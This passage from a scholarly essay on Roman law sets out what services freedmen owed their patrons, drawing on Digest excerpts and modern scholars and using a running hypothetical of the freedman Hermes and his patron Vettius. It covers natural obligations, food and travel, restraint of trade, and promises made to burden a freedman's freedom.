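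Sometimes a freedman could satisfy both patrons with a single day. Gaius gives the case of a copyist who writes books for one patron while guarding the house of the other, who has gone travelling with his family. The copyist can do both at once, so both patrons get their day. Neratius, a jurist of the early second century, had said the same. This did not break the rule against part-days, because each patron still received a full day.

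### When the patron died

Duty services depended on the person who received them, so they ended at the patron's death if his heir came from outside the family. The patron's children were in a stronger position because they took over part of his relationship with the freedman.

A careful patron stipulated for services to himself and his children. Ulpian held that these words covered even a child born after the patron's death. If the freedman's promise named only the patron, Gaius gave the children a claim only if they became the patron's heirs. Julian added that they had to inherit in their own right. In his example, a patron disinherited his son and made the son's slave his heir. The son received the estate through the slave, but Julian refused him the services.

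If the children inherited unequal shares, Ulpian divided the services in the same proportions. If twelve days were owed, a son who took two thirds of the estate could claim eight, and a daughter who took the rest could claim four. Whether the father had released a child from his legal power made little difference. A son he had given up for adoption could also claim, if the father had made him an heir. A patroness's children could claim the services owed to their mother.

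Aristo, a jurist active around AD 100, compared services to money lent, and Pomponius agreed with him. Both, however, would let an outside heir sue for missed days that had fallen due in the patron's lifetime. One would expect this if a missed day was simply a sum of money, which an heir could inherit like any other debt.

Papinian made the same distinction when a patron went bankrupt and his creditors sold his property. The patron kept his action for days that fell due after the sale, because a freedman's attendance on his patron could not be sold. He lost it for earlier days, because the creditors could have the value of any the freedman had missed.

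Ulpian, however, said that if a patron died during a lawsuit over services, an outside heir could not take it over. A son could, even if he was not an heir, unless his father had disinherited him. This is hard to reconcile with Aristo, since a patron who was already suing was suing for missed days. Perhaps Ulpian thought that a claim for duty services stayed personal to the patron's family even after the day had passed, and Aristo thought that it did not. Neither excerpt makes clear which kind of services it concerns, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

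### Services owed by nature

Suppose Hermes had sworn his oath the day before Vettius freed him and had never sworn again. The oath created no legal debt, but Hermes doesn't know this and spends ten days accompanying Vettius around Rome. A friend who knows some law then tells him that he didn't owe the work, and Hermes wants to be paid for his time.

Under Roman law, a man who paid money that he wrongly thought he owed could generally sue to get it back. In Digest 12.6.26.12 Ulpian reports Julian's view that a freedman who had given services in the mistaken belief that he was bound to had no such claim, because "by nature" a freedman owes his patron services. Nor could a freedman recover money he had paid his patron to be let off a duty the patron had asked for.

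This seems to contradict Modestinus's rule that a patron had no claim to services his freedman had not promised. If the freedman owed them by nature, why could his patron not demand them?

Modestinus and Julian were addressing different questions. Modestinus asked whether a patron could get an action, while Julian asked whether a freedman could get his money or time back, and a much weaker kind of debt was enough to prevent that. Julian explains in Digest 46.1.16 that natural obligations are recognized not only by whether an action lies for them but also by whether a person who has paid can reclaim the money. He admits that people who owe such debts are debtors only in a loose sense. Vettius could not have made Hermes come, but once Hermes came, Vettius had received something he was already owed in that loose sense.

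A slave's promise to his master also created a natural obligation, but Julian's reason does not depend on any promise. Hermes would have been in the same position if he had never sworn but only thought he had.

Scholars disagree about how weak these debts were. The Roman law scholar Max Kaser thought the jurists mostly meant debts on which nobody could sue. Waldstein, in *Natura debere, ius gentium und natura aequum im klassischen römischen Recht* ("Owing by nature, the law of nations and natural fairness in classical Roman law"), argues that this is too narrow. Sale and hire, for example, rested on good faith and were common to all peoples, and the jurists called hire "natural", yet Roman courts enforced both. In his view, praetors repeatedly granted actions for natural claims that deserved them, and this drove much of the growth of Roman contract law.

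Services are an exception to this pattern. The praetor did grant an action for them, but only on a promise. If Julian was right that freedmen owed services by nature, then the praetors granted no action on an obvious natural claim. Waldstein himself lists the freedman's oath among the few obligations that came from Rome's own civil law rather than the law common to all peoples. So although the duty to serve a patron was natural, the debt on which he could sue was created by Roman civil law.

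The same reasoning could work against a patron. Waldstein discusses a case from Tryphoninus in which a master owes something to his slave, frees him, and then pays because he mistakenly thinks the freedman could sue him. A master's debt to his own slave was unenforceable in court, but the patron cannot reclaim the money because he has acknowledged a natural debt. Tryphoninus explains that freedom belongs to natural law, whereas the power of masters came in with the law of nations, and that one must likewise judge by nature whether a debt existed when someone tries to reclaim a payment.

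Craft work raised a harder question. Suppose Hermes is a painter and has spent his ten days decorating Vettius's dining room. Julian's reason covers attendance and help, which resemble what a son might do for his father, but it is much less obvious that a freedman owes by nature decorative painting to his former master. Ulpian says that in this case one must consider whether the freedman can reclaim what he gave, and turns to Celsus.

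Celsus began by objecting that the usual remedy for a mistaken payment was to give the thing back, and nobody can give back a day's work. Even if Vettius was willing to paint for Hermes for ten days, it would not be the same work, because the man's strength, the time and the circumstances would differ. A patron could therefore argue that there was nothing to reclaim.

Celsus replied that such work can be given a price, and that people often recover something other than what they gave. If I transfer land to you by mistake, I can recover the crops as well. If I give you a slave by mistake and you sell him in good faith for a low price, you owe me only that price. He concluded that the freedman could recover what it would have cost to hire someone for the work. If a painter cost four sesterces a day, Hermes could claim forty. This is clearly the better view, because otherwise Vettius would have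 a new dining room for nothing, and Pomponius thought it naturally fair that nobody should grow richer through another person's loss.

Perry's statement that the jurists considered services a common and "natural" obligation is correct for duty services but goes too far for craft services. Celsus let the freedman recover the value of craft services, and he could not have allowed this if the freedman had owed them by nature.

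Marcellus discussed a patron who transferred his claim to duty services to one of his creditors. The freedman did not have to work for the creditor, since he owed attendance only to his patron. But if he did the work anyway, he could recover nothing from either man, because the creditor had received only what the patron owed him, and the patron had been entitled to the services by nature. This extends the duty of gratitude a long way, since it bound the freedman to a man he might never have met.

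None of these jurists says whether a person freed under a trust owed the heir services by nature. If freedmen owed services by nature in return for their freedom, he should have owed the heir none, because the testator had given him his freedom. Campanus seems to have thought so, since he called such a freedman's services a present to the heir, which implies that they were not already owed.

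## Which work could be demanded, and on what terms

A patron who named a day and kept within the promised number of days could still ask for the wrong kind of work. The jurists restricted what work he could ask for and how hard he could push the freedman, and they seem to have disagreed about who paid for the freedman's food. A freedman who thought a demand improper could stay at home, wait for his patron to sue, and argue his case in court.

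### Disgrace and danger

Callistratus says in Digest 38.1.38 that a patron can validly impose only services that the freedman can perform without disgrace and without danger to life. For example, a freed prostitute does not owe her patron the same services as before, even if she still earns her living that way. A freed gladiator does not owe his patron any fights, because he might die in one.

A patron could not force a freed gladiator to return to the arena. The freedman could choose to fight for pay, as other free men could, though anyone who did so lost his legal reputation.

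It is harder to say what the jurists meant by disgrace. They cannot have applied the upper-class Roman view that most paid work was disgraceful, because they let patrons demand painting and other crafts. De Pascale (2014), in *Il compenso nell'ars medica* ("Payment in the medical art"), quotes Cicero's version of that view, that a hired man's wage is itself the price of his servitude and that all craftsmen work in a sordid trade. Nor can the jurists have meant all work that damaged a person's legal reputation. Acting did such damage, as Söğüt (2019) notes in *A General Outlook on The Issue of Trade Restrictions in Roman Law*, yet Julian allowed a patron to send his freed actor to perform for friends. No jurist in Digest 38.1 explains why a patron could demand work on the stage but not in a brothel.

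Perry's explanation for both cases is that the jurists wanted a freedwoman to be able to become a respectable married citizen, and her sexual honor was central to that. If she owed sex to her former owner, her position would be much the same as when he owned her. Perry adds that if this duty would disgrace even a working prostitute, it would certainly disgrace any other freedwoman.

The protection was narrow, however. As Perry points out, a patron could apparently still visit the same woman as a paying customer, and nothing stopped him from having an affair with a freedwoman who agreed to it. Owners had almost unrestricted sexual access to their female slaves, and these relationships often continued after manumission. The patron did lose the power to claim sex as a debt. The freed prostitute could now charge him or turn him away, although refusing might have consequences for her. A male patron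 was also his freedwoman's legal guardian, and she needed his approval to make a will or promise a dowry.

Perry also infers from the passage that freedwomen gave their patrons professional work as services, since otherwise Callistratus would not have needed to make an exception for prostitutes. The inference is reasonable, but the jurists also discussed cases that rarely came up, so the passage is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

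### Work that suited the person

According to Paul in Digest 38.1.16, services had to suit the age, rank, health, needs and way of life of both parties. Neratius gives a similar list but considers only the freedman's rank, means, way of life and occupation. In another excerpt, Paul says that a court should not listen to a patron who asks for work that the freedman is too old or too weak to do, or that would damage his standing or way of life. Under these rules, a patron could not have made an elderly freedman carry building stone. He probably could not have made a prosperous shop owner sweep the courtyard, even if the man had done so as a slave.

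The jurists seem to have judged whether work was suitable by the freedman's position when he did it, rather than when he swore the oath. Callistratus says that a freedman who has given up his trade should provide services that fit his rank, such as travelling with his patron. A freedman who did well in life could therefore expect more dignified work, and a freedwoman who rose far enough in rank owed none.

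The trade could change too. Julian says that a painter owes painting for as long as he works as a painter, and both Paul and Callistratus extend this to trades that a freedman learned after manumission. If Hermes the copyist paid for his own training as a painter, Vettius could call on him to paint. This was generous to the patron, who benefited from training he had not provided. But Paul did not always let the patron insist on the work that the freedman had been doing when he was freed.

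Paul adds an exception for a freedman who takes up a dishonorable trade after manumission. Such a man owes the services he could have given when he was freed. Otherwise, a freed painter could have escaped his debt by taking up work too disgraceful for his patron to demand.

### When the patron set the number

When a freedman swore to give as many days of work as his patron thought fit, Celsus held him to a fair number. This avoided both a literal reading, under which the man had promised to work for the rest of his life, and a finding that an oath with no number in it was too vague to enforce.

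He did not say what number was fair. Söğüt, following the legal historian Andreas Wacke, says that the patron had to consider what was proper and ask for nothing excessive. Paul's list of age, rank, health, needs and way of life would have helped a judge decide. If Vettius had demanded three hundred days a year from a copyist with a family to feed, a judge would surely have thought this too many, but he might well have accepted twenty. It is also unclear whether the judge could replace an unfair number with a fair one or whether the patron had to reconsider.

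Celsus argues that people who let someone else decide expect a sensible decision. This is convincing when they choose a neutral outsider, but less so when the creditor decides, since he may also have dictated the oath. A freedman who left the number of days to his patron may not have trusted him and may just have had no say in the wording. But the freedman had no reason to correct Celsus's assumption, because it worked in his favor. It also helped the patron, who kept a valid claim to a fair number of days when he might otherwise have had no claim.

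The rule covered only promises that left the number open. In the same book, Celsus discusses the freedman who promised a thousand days to a slave owned by his two patrons, without suggesting that this was too many. A patron who wanted a lot of work was therefore better off naming a large number than leaving it open.

### Food, clothing and rest

A freedman could not earn money elsewhere while working for his patron, and the jurists appear to contradict each other about who should pay for his food during that time.

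| Jurist | Digest | Who provides for the freedman |
|---|---|---|
| Sabinus, reported by Paul | 38.1.18 | The freedman, but the patron must feed him if he cannot support himself |
| Gaius | 38.1.19 | The freedman, who must have enough time to earn his living |
| Javolenus | 38.1.21 | The patron, who pays for food and transport |
| Javolenus | 38.1.33 | A patron cannot impose services on terms that the freedman feeds himself |
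| Neratius | 38.1.50.1 | The patron, unless he leaves the freedman enough time to earn his living |

Paul's reasoning supports Sabinus. He says that everyone should supply what he has promised at his own expense. Someone who promises to deliver a horse, for example, pays for its hay until he delivers it. On this view, food was part of the freedman's cost of providing a day's work.

In a 1935 essay, which Söğüt summarises, the American scholar A. Arthur Schiller proposed a rule that reconciles most of these texts. A patron who claimed services had to either leave the freedman enough time to earn his keep or support him while the work lasted. Neratius gives the patron almost exactly this choice, which supports Schiller's solution. The rule also makes practical sense, because a freedman who worked ten scattered days a year could feed himself from what he earned on the other days, but one called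 for sixty days in a row could not.

The excerpt from Gaius is harder to explain than the 1932 translation suggests, because in the Latin the freedman must have time to earn his living even on the days when he is giving services. It is hard to see how he could if he owed his patron the whole day. Gaius may have been thinking of light duties that left a man's hands free, like those of the copyist in his own example, who wrote books for one patron while guarding the other's house. Such a man could presumably have copied for a paying customer instead.

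Schiller's solution does not fully explain Javolenus's second statement either, which is an outright ban. Javolenus may have been writing about the terms of the promise. In that case, a patron could expect a freedman with a decent income to feed himself, as Sabinus says, but could not make him swear in advance to do so whatever happened. Or Javolenus may have disagreed with Sabinus. The first reading seems better because the excerpt is about how a patron may impose services, but it is a single sentence, and the compilers of the Digest cut the text around it.

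Perry notes that under the law of AD 4 that also dealt with ungrateful freedmen, a patron who failed to maintain a freedman lost the services the freedman had promised him.

Feeding the freedman must have made some services hardly worth claiming. If a day's work was worth only about two sesterces, a day's food would have cost a good part of that. The patron of a poor freedman with no skills might have done better not to claim his services.

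Gaius and Neratius both say that a freedman must have enough time to look after his body, whatever kind of service he is giving.

### Travelling to the patron

Proculus, a jurist of the mid-first century AD, held that a freedman who lived in a province had to come to Rome to give his services. But the patron lost the days the journey took, so they presumably counted toward what the freedman owed. A freedman who owed twenty days and lived six days from Rome would have given his patron fourteen days of work. Proculus does not mention the journey home.

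According to Javolenus, the freedman had to work where his patron lived, but the patron paid for his food and transport. The patron also lost the days the freedman spent traveling, so he had little reason to summon someone from across the Mediterranean who owed him only ten days.

Proculus assumed that the patron behaved like a good citizen and a careful head of a household, who stayed in Rome or went out to a province. A freedman might well owe his patron his company on a journey, but if the patron preferred to wander the world, the freedman did not have to follow him everywhere.

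Callistratus also counted living with the patron as a duty service, but that did not give patrons a general power to decide where their freedmen lived. In a ruling from the end of the third century, which Söğüt quotes, the emperors Diocletian and Maximian said that freed people could live wherever they chose and that no law made them live with their patrons. The two texts are compatible if a freedman had to stay at his patron's house only on the days of work he owed.

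### The physician who wanted no rivals

Slaves usually learned a trade in their owner's business, and after manumission that trade was the obvious way for them to make a living. Söğüt remarks that a slave dealer's freedman became a slave dealer himself. A patron could therefore end up competing with freedmen he had trained. Wacke (1993), in *Freedom of Contract and Restraint of Trade Clauses*, counts seven passages in the Digest on restraint of trade, several of them about freedmen.

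This was likely to happen in medicine. De Pascale says that Romans treated their sick at home, with the head of the household as doctor, until the second century BC. Trained physicians then arrived from Greece and the East, most of them slaves or freedmen. The physician in Digest 38.1.26, whose own freedmen practised medicine, was a freedman too, though the 1932 translation leaves this out.

A doctor thought he would have many more patients if his freedmen stopped practising medicine, so he demanded that they follow him around instead. Alfenus, when asked, said the doctor was entitled to do this, provided he asked only for services fit for free people. The doctor had to let them rest at midday and take care of their health and honor. Wacke thinks this condition also ruled out the menial and dirty jobs normally left to slaves.

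Alfenus held that a physician was entitled, as a patron, to have his freedmen escort him, even if he mainly wanted to keep them from treating patients.

The second question was how much the freedmen had to pay if they refused. Söğüt, again following Wacke, sets out three possible measures: what the freedmen earned by practising, what the patron lost when patients went to them, and the value of the work they owed him. Alfenus chose the value of the work.

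Suppose one of the freedmen stays away for a day and earns ten sesterces from patients. Eight of those would otherwise have gone to his patron, who could have hired another escort for two. If the freedman owed attendance, he has to pay two sesterces and is still eight better off than if he had obeyed. But Alfenus speaks of the fruits of the men's services, and one could argue that a physician's services are worth what a physician earns. In that case the freedman pays ten and gains nothing. The lower figure seems more natural, because the patron had asked for an escort, not medical treatment. At that figure, the patron's plan could work only if his freedmen were afraid of him or had not worked out that they would earn more by disobeying.

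Historians disagree about what Alfenus approved. Alan Watson, who edited the later English translation of the Digest, thinks it was a complete ban on practising medicine. He argues that a ban limited to the days of attendance would have been pointless, since the freedmen would have been busy escorting their patron anyway. He finds it curious that Alfenus did not treat the agreement as void. Wacke thinks there was no real ban. In his view, the patron could keep his freedmen from their patients only by claiming the days of work they owed him, so the number of days owed limited how long he could do this.

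Wacke's argument is stronger. An order not to practise would have made some sense even on days of attendance, because a physician following someone through the streets may well meet people who want his advice. Watson accepts that the patron could recover nothing for the competition as such, so even on his reading the ban was not enforceable on its own. Still, a patron could seriously harm the freedman by demanding enough days of attendance. Söğüt adds that a freedman who spent long enough walking behind his patron might forget much of his medicine.

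### The clothing merchant's rival

A clothing merchant's freedman wanted to run the same business as his patron, in the same part of the same town, against his patron's wishes. Scaevola saw no reason why he could not, if the patron would suffer no harm (Digest 38.1.45).

Taken literally, the condition would almost always cancel the permission, because a second clothing shop in the same part of town will take some customers from the first. In Digest 37.14.18, Scaevola answered nearly the same question, about a freedman in the same line of business and the same colony as his patron, and said without any condition that the patron could not stop him.

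Wacke and others conclude that the last words of the first answer are a later addition. Waldstein, as Söğüt reports, thinks the words refer only to unfair competition, in which the freedman sets out to harm his patron. This reading explains both answers without assuming that anyone changed the text, which is an advantage given how freely scholars once blamed Justinian's compilers. But "harm" is a very broad word for unfair competition. If Waldstein is right, the harm must also have been more than opening a shop nearby, because Scaevola already knew that the freedman was trading in the same place. Luring away the patron's customers dishonestly would be a better example.

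Other jurists also took the freedman's side. Ulpian wrote that patrons should not forbid their freedmen to carry on lawful business. Papinian held that a freedwoman was not ungrateful if she practised her trade against her patroness's wishes. Without this ruling, a patron who could not sue over competition might have tried to prosecute it as ingratitude, which was an offence.

Scaevola wrote about two hundred years after Alfenus, and Watson thinks the law had changed in between. On his view, patrons in the Republic could apparently make a valid agreement against competition, although they could not sue on it, and later such agreements were invalid. He may be right, but the two cases are also consistent without a change in the law. The physician had a right to some days of his freedmen's time and chose to use them to keep the men from their patients. The merchant wanted his freedman out of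 the clothing trade altogether. Any days the freedman owed would have let the merchant keep him from his shop only on those days, and nothing in the excerpt suggests that he owed any.

Papinian says that a freedman who owed services could not enlist in the army without wronging his patron. This was probably because a soldier would be away for years and, unlike a shopkeeper in the same town, could not come when his patron called.

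### Free work and slave work

Perry argues that through such rules the jurists made a freedman's obligations look like a free person's work rather than a slave's service. A freedman owed particular duties that he had promised, while a slave was always on call. The texts on food and rest support this. Neratius applies his rule to anyone who gives services, so on this point he treats freedmen like other workers.

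Unlike a hired man, who received wages, a freedman worked in return for the freedom he already had. The jurists restricted the kind of work far more than the amount. They protected a freedman's life, health, reputation and chance to earn a living, but Perry notes that little stopped a patron from contracting for a great deal of labor. The praetor refused to enforce some promises that patrons had extracted to oppress their freedmen, but a large number of days was not in itself a reason to refuse.

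The rule about earning a living did at least slow the rate at which a patron could use the days he was owed. A patron owed a thousand days could not take them all in a row unless he fed the freedman throughout. To avoid that expense, he had to spread them out. At fifty days a year they would have lasted twenty years, and a man freed at thirty-five would have finished at fifty-five.

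## How the praetor refused promises that burdened freedom

Some patrons made their freedmen promise money, or a share of whatever they earned, as well as work. Such a promise could be more useful to a patron as a threat than as income. In the late second century BC a praetor limited the claims on which patrons could sue. By the first century AD a freedman also had a defence if his patron had taken a promise in order to keep him afraid and obedient. The jurists called this purpose "burdening freedom" (*onerandae libertatis causa*).

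### The edict of Rutilius

Patrons had once made very harsh demands on their freedmen as repayment for freedom and citizenship, according to Servius, a jurist of Cicero's generation whom Ulpian cites in Digest 38.2.1. Ulpian adds that a praetor called Rutilius was the first to announce that he would allow a patron only two actions, one for services and one for partnership.

This was Publius Rutilius Rufus. *Patronos y libertos* ("Patrons and freedmen"; Masi Doria, 2005) dates his praetorship to 118 BC. Drusus, the praetor in the story about the man who would not repeat his oath, probably held office within a few years of him. Drusus seems to have sided with the patron, while Rutilius reduced what patrons could claim. The two decisions are compatible because Rutilius kept the action for services, which a patron could bring only if the freedman had sworn or promised to perform them.

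Servius was writing about two generations after Rutilius, so he cannot have seen the harsh demands, and the surviving excerpt does not list them. In Digest 38.1.2, Ulpian gives a similar reason for the edict on services, saying the praetor had noticed that claims imposed in return for freedom had become excessive and were oppressing freed people. The 1932 translation calls these claims "demands for services", but the Latin covers anything a patron imposed in return for freedom, so it could include money.

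### Partnership as a punishment

Rutilius allowed a patron and a freedman to agree that the patron would become the freedman's partner if the freedman failed to show respect. Masi Doria takes this to mean that the patron could then claim half of the freedman's income.

Suppose Hermes the copyist has made this agreement with Vettius, and his shop earns 600 sesterces a year after expenses. He keeps all of it as long as he is respectful. If he insults Vettius, or Vettius can persuade a judge that he did, he owes 300 sesterces a year. By comparison, missing ten days of services at four sesterces a day would have cost him a single payment of 40 sesterces.

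Ulpian says that freedmen "used to" give their patrons a share during their lifetimes under the name of partnership. Masi Doria infers that the practice was not rare, but a single verb is weak evidence. Ulpian's remark is also slightly odd, because under the agreement he describes, a respectful freedman would have given nothing. Either patrons often complained of disrespect, or some freedmen had agreed to share their income without that condition.

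Later praetors gave the patron a claim to half the freedman's estate instead, a change that Masi Doria places between 118 and 74 BC. By the early first century AD, Labeo held that a partnership between patron and freedman in return for freedom was plainly void (Digest 38.1.36). Ulpian thought that a freedman whose patron sued on such a partnership needed no defence, because the law itself protected him (44.5.1.7).

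A freedman who had agreed to a void partnership owed nothing in the first place, so he was better protected than one who had to get a defence into the formula.

No jurist explains why the law treated partnership differently. Partners owed each other whatever good faith required, so perhaps a judge in a partnership case could reject an oppressive claim without a special plea. It may also have seemed excessive for a patron to take half of a freedman's income while he lived and half of his estate when he died.

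The rule covered only partnerships made in return for freedom. If Hermes and Vettius later put up equal sums to open a bookshop, nothing in these texts would have made their agreement void.

### Did the edict lighten the load?

Servius and Ulpian present the praetor's intervention as a relief for freedmen, but Perry doubts that it reduced their work much, since a patron could still contract for a great deal of it. He thinks the edict mattered more because it distinguished freedmen from slaves. Before the second century BC, many freed people probably went on living with their patrons and doing the same open-ended work they had done as slaves.

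How much patrons lost depends on how they had enforced their demands before Rutilius. If freedmen obeyed because they lived in the patron's house and had nowhere else to go, patrons had not needed the courts, and Rutilius took little from them by refusing further actions. But Ulpian says that Rutilius would allow no more than two actions, which suggests that earlier praetors had allowed others.

Some scholars think that the position of freedmen worsened over the centuries. Masi Doria attributes this view to Cosentini, who relied on evidence that early freedmen could leave their patrons out of their wills. Masi Doria is cautious about how much this freedom was worth, because the earliest wills were public acts. The people and the priests probably took part in them, and would hardly have approved of a freedman who cut out his patron for no good reason.

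Perry's doubt is convincing about labor, since no source records that Rutilius capped the number of days. It is less convincing about money, because praetors did eventually refuse some promises of money. The two actions that Rutilius allowed seem to exclude all money promises, yet Paul and Ulpian, more than three hundred years later, let patrons sue on several. Perhaps later praetors were more generous to patrons, or perhaps Rutilius never meant to interfere with an agreed price for freedom.

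### A debt kept in reserve

In Digest 44.5.1.5, Ulpian defines a promise that burdens freedom as one the patron imposes so that he can claim it whenever the freedman offends him. The freedman then lives in constant fear of the claim, so he will put up with anything his patron orders.

Such a promise did not have to forbid anything, though the 1932 translation's phrase "restrictions on freedom" suggests a ban on, say, marrying or moving away. Hermes might promise only a sum of money, and Vettius could then use the debt to control where Hermes lived, whom he worked for and what he said in public.

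A freedman particularly needed this defence because the respect he owed his patron barred him from some others, as Koops notes. Ulpian, for example, did not let a freedman plead fraud against his patron, because the accusation would have damaged the patron's reputation (44.4.4.16). The praetor did allow a freedman to accuse his patron of ruling by fear, though this was hardly more respectful.

In a simplified formula, the praetor would tell the judge to order Hermes to pay if it appeared that he owed Vettius 10,000 sesterces, and if Vettius had not taken the promise in order to burden Hermes's freedom. Otherwise, the judge was to dismiss the claim. The judge therefore had to decide why Vettius had taken the promise.

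### Three promises of 10,000 sesterces

Suppose Vettius does not want to free his slave Hermes, and Hermes offers him 10,000 sesterces for his freedom. Vettius accepts and frees him, and the next day Hermes repeats the promise by stipulation. The first promise was void, but Vettius can sue on the second, and Hermes cannot use the defence to block the claim. Paul explains in Digest 44.5.2.2 that the master would not otherwise have freed the slave, and that it would be unjust for him to lose both the slave and the price.

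At four sesterces a day, 10,000 sesterces is 2,500 days of copying, or ten years' work at 250 days a year. Koops cites estimates that slaves in the first century generally cost between 250 and 1,000 days' wages, so Vettius is charging two and a half times the top of that range. For Paul, it is enough that the promise was a price for freedom, whether or not that price was fair.

Suppose that Vettius frees Hermes as a gift and afterwards asks him to promise 10,000 sesterces. Hermes agrees. Vettius does not expect to collect the money and does nothing about it for three years. Then Hermes refuses to give evidence for him in a lawsuit, and Vettius sues for the whole sum. He gets nothing, because the promise burdened Hermes's freedom. By this Paul means that the master freed the slave of his own accord and then wanted a promise of money so that the freedman would fear and obey him, not because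 he wanted to collect it.

In a third version, Hermes managed Vettius's copying business while he was a slave and never handed over 10,000 sesterces he had collected from customers. No court would enforce a slave's debt to his master, so after freeing him Vettius had Hermes promise by stipulation to pay whatever he would have owed if he had been free at the time. Ulpian lets the patron sue. He says a freedman cannot complain that it is a burden not to be allowed to profit from his patron's property (44.5.1.4).

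Hermes could have promised Vettius 10,000 sesterces in much the same words each time, so the judge could not tell from the stipulation which case he had. He had to find out whether Hermes had bargained for his freedom, whether Hermes had handled Vettius's money, and perhaps why Vettius had waited until after a quarrel to sue.

### Buying freedom

The jurists often discussed the price of freedom. Koops counts 190 excerpts in the Digest that deal with slaves who paid for freedom, and in 71 of them the owner set the price during his lifetime rather than by will. Another 101 excerpts concern services. Koops warns that bargains are overrepresented, because lawyers had less to discuss when an owner freed a slave for nothing.

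The price of freedom varied widely. A freedman in Petronius's novel the *Satyrica* says he paid 1,000 denarii, or 4,000 sesterces. An inscription records that a doctor paid 50,000. Masi Doria names him as Publius Decimius Eros Merula, of Assisi, and puts his property at 800,000 sesterces.

Owners often let slaves keep savings, called a *peculium*, although the money legally belonged to the owner. A slave with enough savings could pay before manumission, and the master then did not need a promise. But the slave took a risk, because according to Koops, a master who had agreed to free a slave had only a moral duty to do it. The emperor Diocletian said only that a governor should urge a master who had taken the money to keep his word.

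Some slaves avoided the danger by using their savings to have a third person buy and free them. From the 160s, a slave could go to court to claim his freedom if such a buyer refused to free him. Koops also mentions the murder of Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of Rome, by one of his slaves in AD 61. One explanation Tacitus gives is that Pedanius had agreed on a price for the slave's freedom and then gone back on the agreement.

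Alfenus was asked whether a slave who had paid part of the agreed price for his freedom could get the money back if his master then died and freed him by will anyway. The freedman could reclaim the payments if the master had kept them apart as the slave's savings, but not if he had entered them in his own accounts.

A slave with no savings could offer only a promise, and once freed, he could refuse to renew it, just as he could refuse to repeat his oath. If he did renew it, Paul's rule let his former owner enforce it. Without that rule, a sensible owner would have freed only slaves who could pay in advance, so enforcing the price probably helped some slaves become free, even though it left them in debt.

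Koops argues that only a slave freed without payment could owe services, so a patron could not have both a price and services. The services were much like a loan of the price, which the freedman worked off in instalments. The will that freed Stichus if he promised ten *or* swore to give services fits this well. Koops thinks the rule goes back at least to Hadrian, and cites an imperial ruling of AD 206 for freedom bought by agreement. The evidence for earlier periods is weaker, so in AD 60 Vettius might still have tried to get both 10,000 sesterces and ten days of copying.

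### Promises made at once and promises made later

Ulpian also considers when the freedman made the promise (44.5.1.6). If the patron imposed the debt when freeing him, the freedman has the defence. If the patron imposed it some time later, Ulpian hesitates, because by then nobody could force the freedman to promise anything. But Ulpian still allows the defence if an investigation shows that the freedman submitted only out of fear or excessive respect for his patron.

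Excessive respect for a former master is an unusual ground for escaping a contract, especially since the law required freedmen to be respectful. Ulpian does not say how much respect was excessive. He may have been thinking of a man who had been a slave for thirty years and could not refuse his old master anything, even without being threatened.

This rule about timing seems to conflict with the law of services. Owners were supposed to have the freedman swear immediately after manumission, and that oath was valid. If the defence applied to every debt imposed at the moment of freedom, no patron could have sued on such an oath.

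Ulpian cannot have meant every debt. The praetor promised patrons an action for services in the same edict that set out to restrict their claims. Paul held that a freedman owed the price of his freedom if he renewed his promise to pay it, and a careful owner would have had him renew it on the day he was freed. Ulpian himself upheld a stipulation for money that the freedman had kept from his patron's business, and did not ask how soon after manumission the stipulation was made.

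The timing rule makes sense if it concerned only promises that already looked like burdens on freedom. A judge would first have asked whether the patron had a proper reason for the promise, such as a price, a business debt or a reasonable number of days of work. If the patron had one, it did not matter that the freedman had promised at once. If the patron apparently wanted the debt only as a threat, the date mattered. A freedman who had promised on the morning of his manumission did not have to show that he had felt pressure, as he would have if he had promised five years later.

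If Hermes made his promise on the day of the ceremony, after Vettius had freed him as a gift, it would fail without any inquiry into his state of mind. If he made it five years later, he would need evidence of his state of mind. It would help to show that Vettius's friends were Hermes's main customers and that Vettius had talked of sending them elsewhere. If Hermes had promised the money cheerfully at a party, he would probably lose.

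### Sureties, heirs and creditors

Patrons could try to get round the defence by bringing in other people. Ulpian works through the possibilities in Digest 44.5.1.8–12. In the table, Hermes has promised 10,000 sesterces, and Vettius wanted the promise only as a threat.

| The claim | Does the defence work? |
|---|---|
| Vettius sues Hermes's surety | Yes |
| Vettius sues someone who took on the debt at Hermes's request | Yes |
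| Hermes made the promise to another person because Vettius wished it, and that person sues | Yes |
| Hermes made the promise to Vettius's creditor, in place of what Vettius owed him, and the creditor sues | No, but Hermes can recover the money from Vettius |
| Hermes told his own debtor to promise the money to Vettius, and Vettius sues the debtor | No, but Hermes can recover the money from Vettius |
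| Hermes has died, and Vettius sues his heir | Yes |
| Vettius has died, and his heir sues Hermes | Yes |

The surety needed protection for Hermes's sake. If he had to pay Vettius 10,000 sesterces, he would seek repayment from Hermes, and Vettius would have taken the money from his freedman indirectly. Ulpian says the praetor's purpose would fail if the surety were not protected. Ulpian even lets the freedman use the defence when he appears in court for the person who took on his debt, or becomes that person's heir.

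The creditor, like the other person to whom Hermes promised the money, was an outsider whom Hermes promised to pay because Vettius wanted him to. But the creditor had given up his claim against Vettius, who owed him 10,000 sesterces, and accepted Hermes as his debtor instead. Urseius, a jurist of the first century AD whose opinion survives through his contemporary Cassius, held that the creditor had only received what was due to him. Someone merely standing in for Vettius had lost nothing and deserved no protection.

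Stagl thinks the wider principle of deciding doubtful cases in favor of freedom could override almost any rule, but not the interests of third parties. Here too, the jurists' protection of the freedman disadvantaged his patron but not third parties.

Hermes's own debtor could not object either. Suppose a bookseller owes Hermes 10,000 sesterces and, at Hermes's request, promises to pay Vettius instead. The bookseller already owed the money, so he has no reason to be excused from his promise. The loss falls on Hermes, who can claim the money from Vettius.

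A claim for repayment was less convenient than a defence, because Hermes had to pay or lose the money first and then get the praetor's permission to sue his patron. Ulpian does not discuss a freedman who hands cash to his patron out of fear. Such a freedman could presumably recover it, since it would be strange if he were better off paying his patron's creditor than paying his patron.

In the creditor's case, Hermes could recover the money from his patron, Vettius, unless he had made the promise to settle a dispute about his manumission. This was probably because he had received something in return, since Vettius had stopped questioning whether he was free. But a patron could start such a dispute on purpose. Cicero had claimed that he never properly freed two men who had annoyed him, and a freedman in that position might well have paid to end the dispute. The excerpt does not say whether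 the dispute had to be genuine.

### Twenty sesterces for ten days

Patrons also combined services with money. In Digest 38.1.39, Paul discusses a stipulation in which a freedman promised his patron twenty sesterces if he failed to provide ten days of work.

Under this wording, the freedman had not promised to work, so he owed only the money. If the praetor refused to enforce that debt because it burdened freedom, the patron would have nothing. Paul reports that the praetor therefore treated the freedman as if he had promised only the services. The patron could then sue for the value of the days the freedman missed.

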